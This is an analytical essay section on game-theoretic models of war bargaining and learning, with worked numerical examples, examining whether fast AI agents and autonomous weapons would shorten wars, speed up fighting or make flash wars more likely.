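Fearon and Jin also ask what an ideal mediator could achieve. The mediator asks the rebels whether they are weak or strong. Rebels who answer "weak" get a modest deal at once. Those who answer "strong" get a better deal, but only after surviving a set period of fighting, which discourages weak rebels from lying. This requires both sides to be able to commit in advance to the fighting and the deal, which Fearon and Jin do not think is realistic in war.

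According to a calculation from their formulas, such a mediator could guarantee peace in the insurgency case as long as the government thought the chance of weak rebels was no more than 30 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under ordinary bargaining. But if the government is 75 per cent sure that the rebels are weak, strong rebels must still fight for about 1.6 years under the best possible scheme. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, make the stronger general claim that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. AI agents could run a complicated procedure very quickly, but they could not avoid this limit by inventing a better one.

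### A minimum amount of fighting

Fearon argued in 2013 that the Coase conjecture would hold in war if accepted offers were binding. Fearon and Jin acknowledge that the 2013 paper did not analyse this case correctly. Baliga and Sjöström, also replying to that paper, reach the same conclusion as Fearon and Jin without working out one pattern of bargaining in detail. They prove that every Nash equilibrium of their model, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy, includes some minimum amount of fighting.

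The argument starts from what each side could get by refusing to negotiate. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year for ever, which is worth 20 today at a 5 per cent discount rate. During fighting, the government keeps 0.3 a year and the rebels keep 0.5, whether they are weak or strong. Weak rebels collapse after a year on average, strong rebels never collapse, and the government has a negligible risk of collapse. The government thinks the rebels are weak with probability 0.75. Fighting to the finish is then worth 16 to the government and 10 to strong rebels. The total of 26 exceeds the prize's value of 20, so no opening offer can satisfy both. Baliga and Sjöström call this the lemons condition.

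The government must get at least 16 of the 20 on average. Strong rebels must get at least 10, and the rebels are strong a quarter of the time, so this takes up another 2.5 on average. That leaves at most 1.5 for weak rebels, and since the rebels are weak three quarters of the time, weak rebels can expect no more than 2. But weak rebels can always pretend to be strong and wait for an offer worth 10. Pretending would be worth far more than 2 if that offer came early, so the offer must usually come late.

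With these numbers, strong rebels have at least a 73 per cent chance of fighting for six months or more, and at least a 54 per cent chance of fighting for a year or more. These bounds do not depend on the time between offers.

Baliga and Sjöström also describe an equilibrium in which the government offers nothing while weak rebels imitate strong ones, and only the rebels' survival changes its beliefs. In the worked example, its estimate that the rebels are weak falls from 75 to 30 per cent in a little under two years, and it then offers terms that both types will accept. This equilibrium needs the odd assumption that the government would take the refusal of any earlier offer as proof of strength. The minimum does not depend on that assumption. Fearon and Jin give a more exact account of the bargaining, but Baliga and Sjöström's result makes it much less likely that the long wars are peculiar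 to one equilibrium.

Rational opponents can also fight long wars for other reasons. In the model in *Rational Quagmires* (Krainin, Thomas and Wiseman, 2020), the rebels grow weaker as they fight, and long wars can result even though the two sides keep returning to settlement offers.

### Waiting out an obstinate opponent

Ramos-Mercado (2024), in *Reasons for Peace*, doubts that uncertainty about strength explains many wars. He estimates that in about a quarter of wars, one side faced an opponent with ten times its military capacity and almost certainly knew it. In his model, both sides know who is stronger, but they don't know whether the other side is obstinate, meaning that it demands the whole prize and will never give in, perhaps out of vengeance or ethnic hatred.

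Each side has only a small chance of being obstinate, but a calculating side gains by acting obstinate. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. The longer a side endures its losses, the stronger the evidence that it is obstinate. Ramos-Mercado argues that the order and timing of offers do not affect the outcome. If so, exchanging offers at machine speed would gain nothing.

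In Ramos-Mercado's model, when the sides spend more of their time fighting, the weaker side is more likely to give in at the start, and if it doesn't, concessions come sooner. A ceasefire during negotiations has the opposite effect because it makes holding out easier. He tests this on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and finds that talks shorten the fighting only if it continues during the talks. To separate cause from effect, he uses changes in population and in steel and energy production as outside influences on when the sides negotiate. But these also affect how well a country can fight, so the test is not strong.

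The model also includes rare battlefield events, which Ramos-Mercado calls information. Each one destroys part of the prize, and one side may then give in immediately. If neither does, a new war of attrition begins in which both concede at a higher rate, because fighting harms them as much as before but the prize is smaller.

His equations imply that more frequent events lead to faster concessions, though he does not single out this effect. In a worked example, fighting over a prize worth 1 costs a side 0.5 a year, and each event destroys half of what remains of the prize. Each side wins outright at a rate of 0.1 a year, talks break down for good at the same rate, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Before the first event, that side's opponent concedes at a rate of 0.59 a year if events come once a year, and 0.60 if they come ten times a year. The first event raises the rate to about 1.3.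 More frequent "information" of this kind therefore shortens the war mainly by destroying the prize sooner, which leaves less to hold out for.

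## What happens when fighting speeds up as much as learning?

In all the models so far except Ramos-Mercado's, offers and reasoning became faster while the yearly risk of defeat stayed the same. AI agents that think faster will often fight faster too, at least in networks and other places where a human decision used to be the slowest step. The outcome depends on whether everything speeds up together, only the fighting speeds up, or the first battle becomes decisive enough to end the conflict.

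### The same war on a faster clock

In Fearon and Jin's model of a government and a rebel group, three features of a round matter, whatever its length: how much less the sides value income that arrives one round later, how likely a round of fighting is to end in one side's defeat, and how much income each side keeps while it fights. If the gap between offers shrinks to a tenth of its length while the yearly discount rate and the yearly collapse risk both rise tenfold, these features stay the same. The sides then make the same offers and reach the same beliefs after the same number of rounds.

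In a worked example with the insurgency figures and nearly continuous offers, the longest possible war shrinks from 2.64 years to 96 days if every rate rises tenfold, and to 83 seconds if every rate rises a millionfold. The chance that weak rebels collapse before they settle stays the same. If strong rebels fight until the last offer, they and the government together still lose about 2.5 per cent of the prize's value. With the tenfold rise, they lose it in a tenth of the time, so the damage per day, as a share of the prize, is ten times as great.

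Raising the discount rate is the doubtful step. That rate measures how much the sides lose by getting the prize later, and faster software doesn't change it by itself. If two trading agents want the same block of computing time tonight, the prize will be worthless tomorrow, so they lose a lot with every delay. But a government that wants a province doesn't become less patient because its weapons are faster. For agents that fight on a government's behalf, it makes more sense to leave the discount rate at 5 per cent a year and speed up only the combat.

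### When only the fighting speeds up

In the insurgency case, the government keeps g = 0.3 of a yearly income of 1 during the fighting, weak rebels keep r_w = 0.1, and strong rebels accept no less than 0.5. The government defeats weak rebels after a year on average, so their collapse risk λ_w is 1 per year. If AI weapons let the government do this in about five weeks, λ_w rises to 10 per year.

The limit T is the length of fighting at which weak rebels gain nothing by holding out for the strong rebels' terms. As a worked example, these are the steps for λ_w = 10:

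- The least that weak rebels accept: x_w = ρr_w ÷ (ρ + λ_w) = 0.005 ÷ 10.05 = 0.0005 a year
- The value to the government of fighting them: w_w = (ρg + λ_wπ) ÷ (ρ + λ_w) = 10.015 ÷ 10.05 = 0.9965 a year
- The room for a deal without regret: A = (1 − 0.9965 − 0.0005) ÷ (0.5 − 0.0005) = 0.0060
- The limit: T = log(1 ÷ 0.0060) ÷ 10.05 = 5.12 ÷ 10.05 = 0.51 years
- The chance that weak rebels survive that long: e^(−10 × 0.51) = 0.6 per cent

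With λ_w = 1, the same steps give a T of 2.7 years and a 7 per cent chance of survival. Combat is ten times as fast, but T has fallen only to about a fifth of its previous value, so weak rebels who fight until T are much less likely to survive.

This happens because a government that can beat weak rebels in five weeks will willingly give them at most 0.0035 a year, compared with 0.033 before. The strong rebels' terms of 0.5 are now about 140 times as good as anything weak rebels could get by admitting their weakness, up from 15 times. Weak rebels are therefore more tempted to imitate strong ones, and deterring them takes a more dangerous period of fighting.

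But few weak rebels fight for that long. Fearon and Jin give a formula, part of which is still a conjecture, for how the government's beliefs change when offers are nearly continuous. The last three rows below come from a worked example that uses this formula and assumes, as before, that the government starts out 75 per cent sure that the rebels are weak.

| | Weak rebels last a year on average | Weak rebels last five weeks on average |
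|---|---|---|
| Limit T | 2.7 years | 0.51 years |
| Chance that weak rebels survive until T | 7% | 0.6% |
| Longest possible war | 2.64 years | 0.50 years |
| Weak rebels defeated before they settle | 22% | 25% |
| Average fighting per dispute | 0.83 years | 0.14 years |

The share of weak rebels that the government crushes barely rises, because weak rebels also settle faster. At the start of the slower war, they accept offers at a rate of about 12 a year and collapse at a rate of 1. In the faster war, the rates are about 93 and 10. Fearon and Jin find that, in general, weak rebels accept offers at a higher rate when survival is better evidence of strength, so the government learns more from refusals as well as from the fighting.

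The example assumes that a year of fighting costs the same however decisive the fighting is, which favours fast combat. On that assumption, the income lost per dispute falls to about a sixth. If weapons that win ten times sooner also did ten times as much damage per day, the loss would be larger than before fighting sped up, ignoring how the extra damage would change the offers.

The result also depends on the fighting being informative. In the case where strong rebels would win three wars in four and weak rebels one in four, both kinds of war take a year on average to produce a winner, so the rebels' survival is no evidence of whether they are strong. The longest possible war lasts 5.4 years, and the chance that nobody has won by then is 0.4 per cent. If both sides can win ten times as fast, the longest war lasts about one year and the chance falls to 0.004 per cent. At either speed, almost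 every war that gets past the opening offers ends in victory for one side.

Weak rebels do much worse if the government can go back to war after they accept an offer. Fearon and Jin show that if the government would cut its terms to the minimum at any sign of weakness, weak rebels refuse any offer that only they would accept, so the government can learn how strong the rebels are only from whether they survive. In a worked example of the insurgency, it takes 5 years of fighting before the government believes that it probably faces strong rebels and offers acceptable terms. Only one weak group in 147 lasts that long. With combat ten times as fast, the wait falls to about nine months, and only one in 1,500 survives it. Faster fighting therefore makes little difference to the outcome for weak rebels, but it brings their almost certain defeat forward by about eleven months on average.

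### When one battle can settle the war

Battles can become more decisive without becoming more frequent. Suppose that A still needs thirteen battles to learn whether B is strong, as in the earlier example, but that each battle carries a different risk of ending the war through one side's collapse. In a worked example, the chance that the war lasts through all thirteen is (1 − k)¹³:

| Collapse risk per battle (k) | Chance of getting through 13 battles |
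|---|---|
| 2% | 77% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 1% |

The sides will usually learn what they need and still have something to divide at 2 per cent, but almost never at 30 per cent.

Holding the number of battles at thirteen is too pessimistic, though. A more decisive battle can also reveal more, because a weak B is less likely to survive it. The next table starts with the original risks and then changes them, while the odds that B is strong must still grow ninefold. The last column is the evidence from one battle (the logarithm of the likelihood ratio) divided by the risk to a strong B.

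| Collapse risk, strong B and weak B | Battles needed | Chance that a strong B survives them | Evidence per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 13 | 51% | 3.4 |
| 10% and 40% | 6 | 53% | 4.1 |
| 20% and 80% | 2 | 64% | 6.9 |
| 30% and 40% | 15 | 0.5% | 0.5 |

If both risks double or quadruple, A needs far fewer battles, and a strong B is slightly more likely to survive them. In the last row, the battles are much more dangerous but reveal little about whether B is strong or weak. An attack that disables almost any network, well defended or not, would have this effect. We can't tell from speed or violence alone whether faster combat prevents learning, because the sides also need enough information for each unit of damage they suffer.

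This has a limit. If every battle ends the war, A learns B's strength too late to make another offer, and the costly-process model reduces to a costly-lottery model.

### Frequent mild wars and rare severe ones

*Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) works out a simple lottery of this kind for two countries. Country 1 makes a single demand for a share x of a prize worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Country 2 knows the probability p that country 1 would win, while country 1 thinks every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. War costs country 1 c₁ and country 2 c₂, and the total, C, is less than 1.

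Country 2 refuses if it expects more from fighting than the demand would leave it, which happens when p is below x − c₂. If country 1 raises its demand slightly, it gains a little in every case where country 2 still accepts. But country 2 refuses in a few more cases, and in each of these country 1 loses C compared with a demand that country 2 would barely have accepted. Country 1 therefore sets its demand where the expected gain and loss are equal, which happens when the probability of acceptance is C. The probability of war is then 1 − C.

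As a worked example, multiplying the chance of war by its cost gives an expected loss of C(1 − C):

| Total cost of war (C) | Chance of war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 |

In a hundred disputes, a cost of 0.2 would lead to 80 wars that each destroy a fifth of the prize, while a cost of 0.8 would lead to 20 wars that each destroy four fifths. Either way, the countries lose the value of 16 prizes. If the cost C reaches 1, country 1 makes a demand that every type of opponent accepts, and there is no war.

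More destructive weapons can thus raise or lower the expected loss, depending on whether they start above or below 0.5. The exact symmetry comes from assuming that every p is equally likely, and other beliefs would give a different curve. Equal averages can also be misleading, because a firm or a country might recover from several mild wars but not from a single severe one.

The formula doesn't include speed, so a war that destroys a fifth of the prize in one second counts the same as one that does so over a year. When a war is this fast, the countries lose the chance to stop after the first tenth of the damage. But a side that expects to be able to stop early has less reason to avoid starting a war. For example, Slantchev's weak state, which fights briefly and then settles with an opponent who overestimates it, would not dare to try this if war were a lottery that neither side could stop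 partway.

### Schelling on wars that last a few hours

The idea that a war can be too fast to bargain in predates modern AI. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argues that nuclear weapons changed war more through their speed than through the number of people they could kill. He thinks the United States could probably have exterminated the Japanese in 1945 without them, since Japan was defenceless, but it would have taken a long campaign that nobody would have had the will to finish. Nuclear weapons could do the same in the time a person can stay awake. Leaders would have little time to reflect, and governments would find it harder to keep central control.

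Earlier wars stayed limited because, once the loser's army was defeated and the winner could threaten the loser's population, the two sides usually negotiated before the winner carried out the threat. With nuclear weapons, each side can devastate the other's cities without first defeating its army, so any restraint has to come during the fighting. Schelling suggests that people said so little about how to end an all-out war because they expected it to stop only when both sides had used up everything they had, which is close to what a costly-lottery model assumes.

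Schelling adds that a slow war gives leaders time to settle, but they may not use it. The First World War could have stopped at any point after the Battle of the Marne in September 1914. Governments had years to reconsider their aims, count their losses and discuss terms, but they fought on as mechanically as if computers had been in charge. He remarks that computers might have learned faster from experience, and that compressing the four years of suffering into four days might have been a blessing.

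A side that can destroy everything at once may still choose not to. In a later passage of the book, quoted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling discusses the "no-cities" strategy that US defence secretary Robert McNamara announced in 1962, in which a country attacks the enemy's forces but spares its cities. If the country could destroy the cities just as easily twelve or forty-eight hours later, they are worth more as hostages, because the enemy still has something to lose. Similarly, an AI agent able to disable ten thousand machines in a second could disable only ten and make an offer, but it would have to be confident that its opponent couldn't use the pause to disable it first.

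### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre coined the term "flash war" for the modern version of this worry. In a flash war, automated systems would react to each other too quickly for anyone to intervene, as they did in the flash crash on the American stock market. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have nothing similar.

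In his interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Scharre suggested that it might take several decades for the pace of war to exceed human control. He expects the change to grow out of existing automation. Warships have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s because a crew can't always react in time. He imagines similar automation along a whole front, with thousands of drones on each side responding to the other side's moves. Commanders would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step in during play.

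Armed forces might accept this even if they disliked it. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions than people but made them faster.

Whether such a war could stop depends on who has the authority to settle it. Agents that can fight at machine speed could also exchange offers at machine speed, which would be close to the first case above, where the same war happens faster. The danger is greatest if the weapons act on their own and only ministers may agree to terms. Suppose ministers need a month to make an offer and get an answer. With the insurgency figures, weak rebels have a 92 per cent chance of surviving a month of fighting at the original speed. That chance falls to 43 per cent if combat is ten times as fast, and to about one in 4,000 if it is a hundred times as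 fast, so the war is nearly always over before the ministers get their first reply.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, are more concerned with how such a war might begin. They picture a crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. The control software has a fraction of a second to react to a sign of attack, and it may have to counter-attack or lose its own drones. The sign could be false, since sunlight might look like a rocket's flame or one drone might malfunction. Neither country can rehearse the encounter or foresee every way the two sets of software might interact.

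They contrast this with the false alarms of the Cold War, when sunlight reflected from clouds and a training tape loaded by accident both looked like nuclear attacks. Both times, people checked again and held back. They had time because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. Washington and Moscow also had a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack at a given moment. Its sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. When the alarm sounds, the odds of an attack rise from 1:999 to about 1:10, so an agent that counter-attacks immediately will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. If it can wait for a second, independent sensor of the same quality, another alarm raises the odds to about 10:1, and no alarm returns them to 1:999. A faster processor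 does not help, because the agent has already drawn the correct conclusion from the first alarm. It needs the second reading, and its opponent's weapons may be too fast for it to wait.

Altmann and Sauer limit their argument to opponents that both have autonomous weapons. Their argument is also more about a mistake at the start of a conflict than a failure to learn afterwards. Two agents that had exchanged fire by accident would still need a way to tell each other it was an accident, and a reason to believe it. Human delay prevented some disasters during the Cold War, but this supports the argument only partly, because nobody has comparable experience of autonomous swarms in a crisis.

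The political scientist Michael Horowitz is less certain which way the effect goes. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed may let a country win a war sooner but may also make it lose sooner. He saw a potentially large risk that this would make crises less stable. A country that fears a very quick defeat has more reason to attack first, even if it would rather wait.

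Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, reviews both sides of the debate as it applies to nuclear weapons and concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to settle it. One side emphasises the risks of machine error, overconfidence and speed, while the other emphasises the possibility that leaders will recognise those risks and become more careful about what they automate. Horowitz thinks each view could be right at a different time. When a technology is new, people may trust it too much and stop looking for mistakes. Once it has improved, they may trust it too little.

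He expects the choice to depend mainly on how confident a country is in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country has little need to let machines escalate on their own if it is sure it can retaliate, but it has more reason to take that risk if it fears losing its weapons in the first minutes.

Horowitz writes about nuclear-armed states and specialised AI tools, but something similar should hold for AI agents in smaller disputes. An agent that keeps a secure reserve, such as backup systems its opponent can't reach, has a low risk of collapse in any one battle. It can lose the first exchange, learn from it and make another offer.

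Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Countries would share information about how they deploy these systems, which might help them recognise an accident before they respond to it.

### The case for slow and inconclusive wars

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay expect the use of AI in war to bring uncertainty, organisational friction and lasting controversy instead of "rapid robotic wars". They argue that machine learning makes statistical prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment about aims that prediction needs. War may provide little of either. In the article's abstract, which Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints, they predict that armed forces will become more complex as they try to supply both, and that their enemies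 will attack the data and the judgment.

Lindsay is blunter in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), where he jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be." He observes that over the past fifty years, armed forces have come to depend more on information systems and have also had more trouble with coordination and more frustration in long conflicts. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), a reply to economists who study AI, he compares the present excitement with earlier revolutions in gunpowder and aviation, which needed major changes beyond the new weapons.

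The historical pattern is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. Many of the long wars of that period were against insurgents, who are hard to defeat with or without computers. The argument about data is stronger, because it applies to machines as much as to staffs. An agent that reads the traces of each battle well needs fewer battles, but an opponent can remove that advantage by planting false traces, and the agent may not notice.

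The organisational argument applies less well to agents with authority to fight and settle, since much of the friction Goldfarb and Lindsay describe arises between people. Where governments keep that authority, the argument applies fully. Offers to settle then come slowly, however fast the weapons are, and the length of the war depends on how much damage each clash can do. If no single clash threatens either side with collapse, two governments could fight for years even if most clashes last seconds. Even a brief clash in computer networks could set off a longer war elsewhere, for example if it disturbed a nuclear command system and the owner took this for the start of an attack.

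## Can agents learn more and still fight, or fight more?

Two sides can learn more and still fight, although fast learners are expected to fight very little because knowing more should make agreement more likely. The examples so far mostly support this idea. When A lost a skirmish to a strong B, it asked for less and avoided a war. But news about an opponent changes both a side's beliefs and its demands, and the new demand can still be too high. One side can also learn something in secret, which may cause a war that would not have happened if both sides had remained ignorant.

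### What one skirmish does to the risk of war

Fey starts from the lottery in the last section, in which country 1 makes a single demand without knowing its chance p of winning a war. He then lets country 1 see the result of a skirmish before making the demand. Country 1 wins the skirmish with the same probability p, so a win raises its estimate of p and a loss lowers it. The skirmish does no damage and leaves p itself unchanged, so it could equally be a training exercise, a spy's report or another country's war, such as the American Civil War, which European governments sent officers to observe.

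The table gives a worked example in which a war costs each country 0.1, or 0.2 in total.

| What country 1 has seen | Its demand | Country 2 fights if p is below | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.80 | 80% |
| A lost skirmish | 0.70 | 0.60 | 84% |
| A won skirmish | 0.92 | 0.82 | 67% |

After a loss, country 1 knows that country 2 is probably strong. If it kept its old demand of 0.90, the chance of war would be 96 per cent. Asking for 0.70 reduces this to 84 per cent, which is still higher than before the skirmish. Country 1 could reduce the risk further by asking for even less, but it would then get less from every opponent that would have conceded 0.70. War does so little damage in this case that the extra safety isn't worth it. After a win, the risk would fall to 64 per cent if country 1 kept its old demand, but it asks for more, which raises the risk to 67 per cent.

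A win and a loss are equally likely beforehand, so in this example news of the skirmish's result lowers the average chance of war from 80 per cent to about 76 per cent. Half the time, though, the news leaves the two countries closer to war.

Fey shows that bad news raises the risk of war whenever the total cost of war is less than a quarter of the prize. Good news raises it when the total cost is more than three quarters of the prize, provided that country 1's own cost is at least a quarter of the prize. In a worked extension of his formulas, a skirmish lowers the average risk unless the total cost is above about 0.9 of the prize. At 0.95, split equally, a skirmish raises the average risk from 5 to 9 per cent. War is then so costly that an uninformed country 1 asks for barely more than every opponent would concede, and winning a skirmish leads it to ask for more.

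Earlier work had found that less uncertainty means less war, but it held country 1's average estimate of its chances fixed, and real news changes that estimate too. News can even make a side less certain. In another of Fey's examples, country 1 would win with probability 0.8 against a weak opponent and 0.6 against a strong one. It is 75 per cent sure at first that its opponent is weak, but only 60 per cent sure after losing one skirmish.

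### More skirmishes

The effect persists after more skirmishes. Fey proves that for any number of skirmishes n, the costs of war can be low enough that the results raise the risk with probability at least n/(n + 1). With nine skirmishes, that is at least 90 per cent.

The increase in risk is small because, when costs are very low, war is almost certain in his model even without any news. For example, if the total cost is 0.1, losing five skirmishes in a row (a one-in-six chance) raises the risk of war from 90 to 95 per cent.

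Fey also lets each skirmish weaken the loser. This narrows the range of costs for which bad news raises the risk, but doesn't eliminate it. In a further version, country 1 makes an offer before the skirmish as well as after it. Every type of country 2 refuses the early offer, even a weak one that the skirmish could expose. Country 1 knows that only the weakest opponents would be tempted, so it asks for too much. This version is a poor guide to bargaining during a war, because country 2 loses nothing by waiting for the skirmish, whereas in the costly-process models a side does lose by waiting for a battle.

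Fey suggests that these mixed effects may explain why studies of real wars disagree. He cites Kristopher Ramsay, who found little connection between battle results and the end of wars, and Jeffrey Kaplow and Erik Gartzke, who found preliminary support for the view that less uncertainty means less conflict.

### Learning in secret

In Fey's model, country 2 knows its own strength from the start. Real governments often have to discover theirs through military exercises, weapons tests or proxy wars. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) study what happens when a state can pay to learn its own strength privately.

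In their model, A makes one offer and B accepts it or fights. At first neither side knows how strong B is. B can pay to find out before the offer arrives, and A can't see whether B has done so. B's strength may affect its chance of winning, its cost of fighting, or both.

If A believes that B hasn't learned, A offers exactly what B expects to get from a war on average, and B accepts. But B also gains most from learning when it receives this offer. It is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so almost any news would change its decision.

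This worked example is based on two of the paper's illustrations, in which strength affects B's chances of winning and its losses from fighting equally. When uncertainty is modest, a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.25 on average, and its value to B lies between 0 and 0.5. A would offer 0.25 to an uninformed B and about 0.42 to an informed B, because A can predict fairly well which informed types would refuse, and a better offer avoids a damaging war with most of them. When uncertainty is great, a war reduces each side's payoff by only about 0.06 on average, and its value to B lies between 0 and 0.875. A would offer about 0.44 to an uninformed B but only 0.23 to an informed B, because A would have to give up too much to satisfy strong types, and fighting them does little damage.

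| Price of learning, as a share of the prize | Chance that B learns | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest uncertainty** | | |
| Above 0.063 | 0% | 0% |
| Just below 0.063 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 79% | 27% |
| Below 0.007 | 100% | 17% |
| **Great uncertainty** | | |
| Above 0.109 | 0% | 0% |
| Just below 0.109 | 77% | 39% |
| 0.06 | 77% | 64% |
| Just above 0.030 | 77% | 80% |
| Below 0.030 | 100% | 74% |

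War is most likely when the price of learning is moderate, for different reasons in the two cases. At a moderate price, B can't always learn, because A would then make the offer suited to an informed opponent, and at that offer the information is no longer worth its price. B can't always stay ignorant either, because A would go back to the offer that makes learning most valuable. B therefore learns only some of the time, and A has to guess whether B is informed.

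When uncertainty is modest, A settles on an offer between 0.25 and 0.42. War happens only if B has learned that it is stronger than A's offer allows for. As learning gets easier, B learns more often, which raises the risk of war, but A also offers more, which lowers the risk by a larger amount.

When uncertainty is great, A sometimes offers 0.23 to a B that hasn't learned anything, and B refuses because it expects 0.44 from a war. Gibilisco and colleagues describe this as an accidental war, caused by A making an offer suited to a different type of B. Learning would have prevented some of these wars, because a B that discovers it is weak will accept 0.23. The risk of war therefore drops from 80 to 74 per cent once learning is easy enough for B to do it every time.

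AI agents may be able to test themselves with far fewer resources than armies need, for example by running attacks against copies of their own systems. If the resources needed fall from high to moderate, the model implies more war. A further fall can reduce the risk of war again, but never to zero, which was the risk when neither side knew anything.

The result depends on B's strength being secret. If both sides learned it, A would offer exactly what a war was worth to B, and they wouldn't fight. They wouldn't have to learn everything about each other. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if both know their chances of winning, dividing the prize in proportion to those chances is better for both than war, whatever their private costs of fighting.

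Gibilisco and colleagues assume that B decides whether to learn before it sees the offer. They note that if A could make its offer first, it would sometimes offer enough for B to accept without investigating. An agent that can make offers faster than its opponent can run tests might be able to avoid some wars this way. Gibilisco and colleagues also leave open what would happen if A could learn about itself, or if B publicised that it had run an exercise but concealed the result.

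### Aims that battles don't reveal

Once a war has begun, some facts about an opponent are harder to learn than others. Spaniel and Bils (2018), in *Slow to Learn*, consider uncertainty about how far one side wants to conquer the other. If bargaining consists of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, this uncertainty has exactly the same effect as uncertainty about who would win, but the effects differ when the sides bargain while fighting.

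Screening depends on delay being worse for one type than for another. But a B that wants a border province and a B that wants the whole country may have equally good armies and suffer equally from another month of war. In that case, A can't fully tell them apart by making them wait. Spaniel and Bils find that wars then last longer and that nobody benefits. They suggest that this helps to explain why wars over territory differ from other wars, and why wars between states differ from civil wars.

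Faster updating wouldn't help much, because A can't learn B's aims from battles if both types fight equally well. A would need other evidence, such as whether B stops after taking the province, and B may not provide it until late in the war.

### Losses that build up out of sight

In the earlier thirteen-battle example, B was equally likely to collapse in every battle, so each battle it survived made A more pessimistic. But in a war of attrition, losses can mount for a long time without any visible gain, until one side suddenly runs out of men or the will to continue. *Bargaining or Breakthrough?* (Kocher, 2012) gives the example of the Battle of Verdun, where the German chief of staff Erich von Falkenhayn is said to have planned to exhaust the French army through casualties. Germany had more men and was killing French soldiers faster than it lost its own.

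Krainin and colleagues model a government fighting rebels who are growing weaker but whose strength it doesn't know. The longer the rebels survive, the more hopeful the government may become that they are about to collapse. The researchers apply this to the American experience in Vietnam.

A worked example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can be rational. The government thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the rebels can never be exhausted. If they can be, it expects them to collapse in one of the first ten battles, each equally likely.

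| Battles the rebels have survived | Chance that they can never be exhausted | Chance that they collapse in the next battle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 8 | 63% | 19% |
| 9 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

After nine battles, the government is three times as likely as at the start to be facing rebels it can't beat, but it is also three times as likely to win the next battle. It has good reason to fight once more, as it did after each previous battle. An agent that updated instantly would make the same choice. It would do better only if it had another kind of evidence, such as a count of the rebels' remaining fighters.

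Krainin and colleagues also find that war can become more likely when the government is less uncertain or has more power to commit itself. A government may gain on average by committing in advance to continue a wasteful war.

### Learning without making concessions

In most models where fighting moves the sides toward agreement, the sides take turns. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (Langlois and Langlois, 2011), the rivals instead fight continuously and can make, change or accept offers at any moment.

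The rivals still learn, because an opponent that holds out for another day is less likely to be one of the weaker types. But they don't use this to narrow their differences. Both stick to extreme demands until much of the war has been fought, hoping the other will give in. In a model where the sides take turns, accepting an offer now saves a side from a fixed and damaging delay. That reason to settle disappears if it can accept the same offer a moment later.

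This seems to conflict with the Coase conjecture, in which very fast offers bring almost immediate peace. Langlois and Langlois explain that even when the gap between turns is extremely short, a side still has to wait for its next chance to speak, which isn't true when turns are abolished. The strategic situation also differs, because in Fearon and Jin's model only the government makes offers and only the rebels have private information, while here both sides make demands and try to outlast each other.

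It is unclear which model AI agents would resemble. Software acts in small steps, but two programs that can each send a message at any time have no agreed order of turns. If Langlois and Langlois are right, faster updating would not help such agents, since their rivals already update continuously. Negotiation rules that impose turns and a substantial penalty for each refusal might help more.

Their result doesn't cover uncertainty about military capabilities, which would have required adding chance to their equations for battle losses. They also leave out equilibria in which different types behave alike, on the grounds that nobody would learn anything in them. The article is best read as an objection to the claim that learning leads naturally to compromise, but it doesn't show that rivals with freely timed offers always hold out.

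### Agents that start from different beliefs

Most of these models assume a common prior, meaning that the two sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) drops this assumption. In its model, two nations disagree about how the world works, and so about who would win, even when neither is hiding anything.

In a simplified example, A puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, and B puts A's chance at 10 per cent. These are the estimates an open-minded observer would reach after seeing A win eight battles in a row or lose eight in a row, respectively. Both sides then watch the same battles. After n battles, the gap between their estimates is 8 ÷ (10 + n), regardless of who won them. If a war costs the two sides 0.2 in total, a bargaining range appears only when the gap falls below 0.2, which takes just over 30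 battles.

As in the thirteen-battle example, faster fighting would shorten this but faster inference wouldn't. The sides also keep what they have learned. A war of 70 battles leaves a gap of only 0.1, so they could probably settle their next dispute without fighting. Similarly, in Smith and Stam's model, a long war makes later disputes less likely to turn violent than a short one does. If a later dispute leads to war anyway, that war tends to be shorter when the earlier one was longer and more damaging.

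Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that different priors explain too little. If the two nations' views don't differ because of information, education or experience, it isn't clear why they differ. Saying that nations fight because they started with different beliefs is then close to saying that they fight because they like to. Fey and Ramsay also show that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam suppose, because the same news can move the beliefs of two rational sides further apart.

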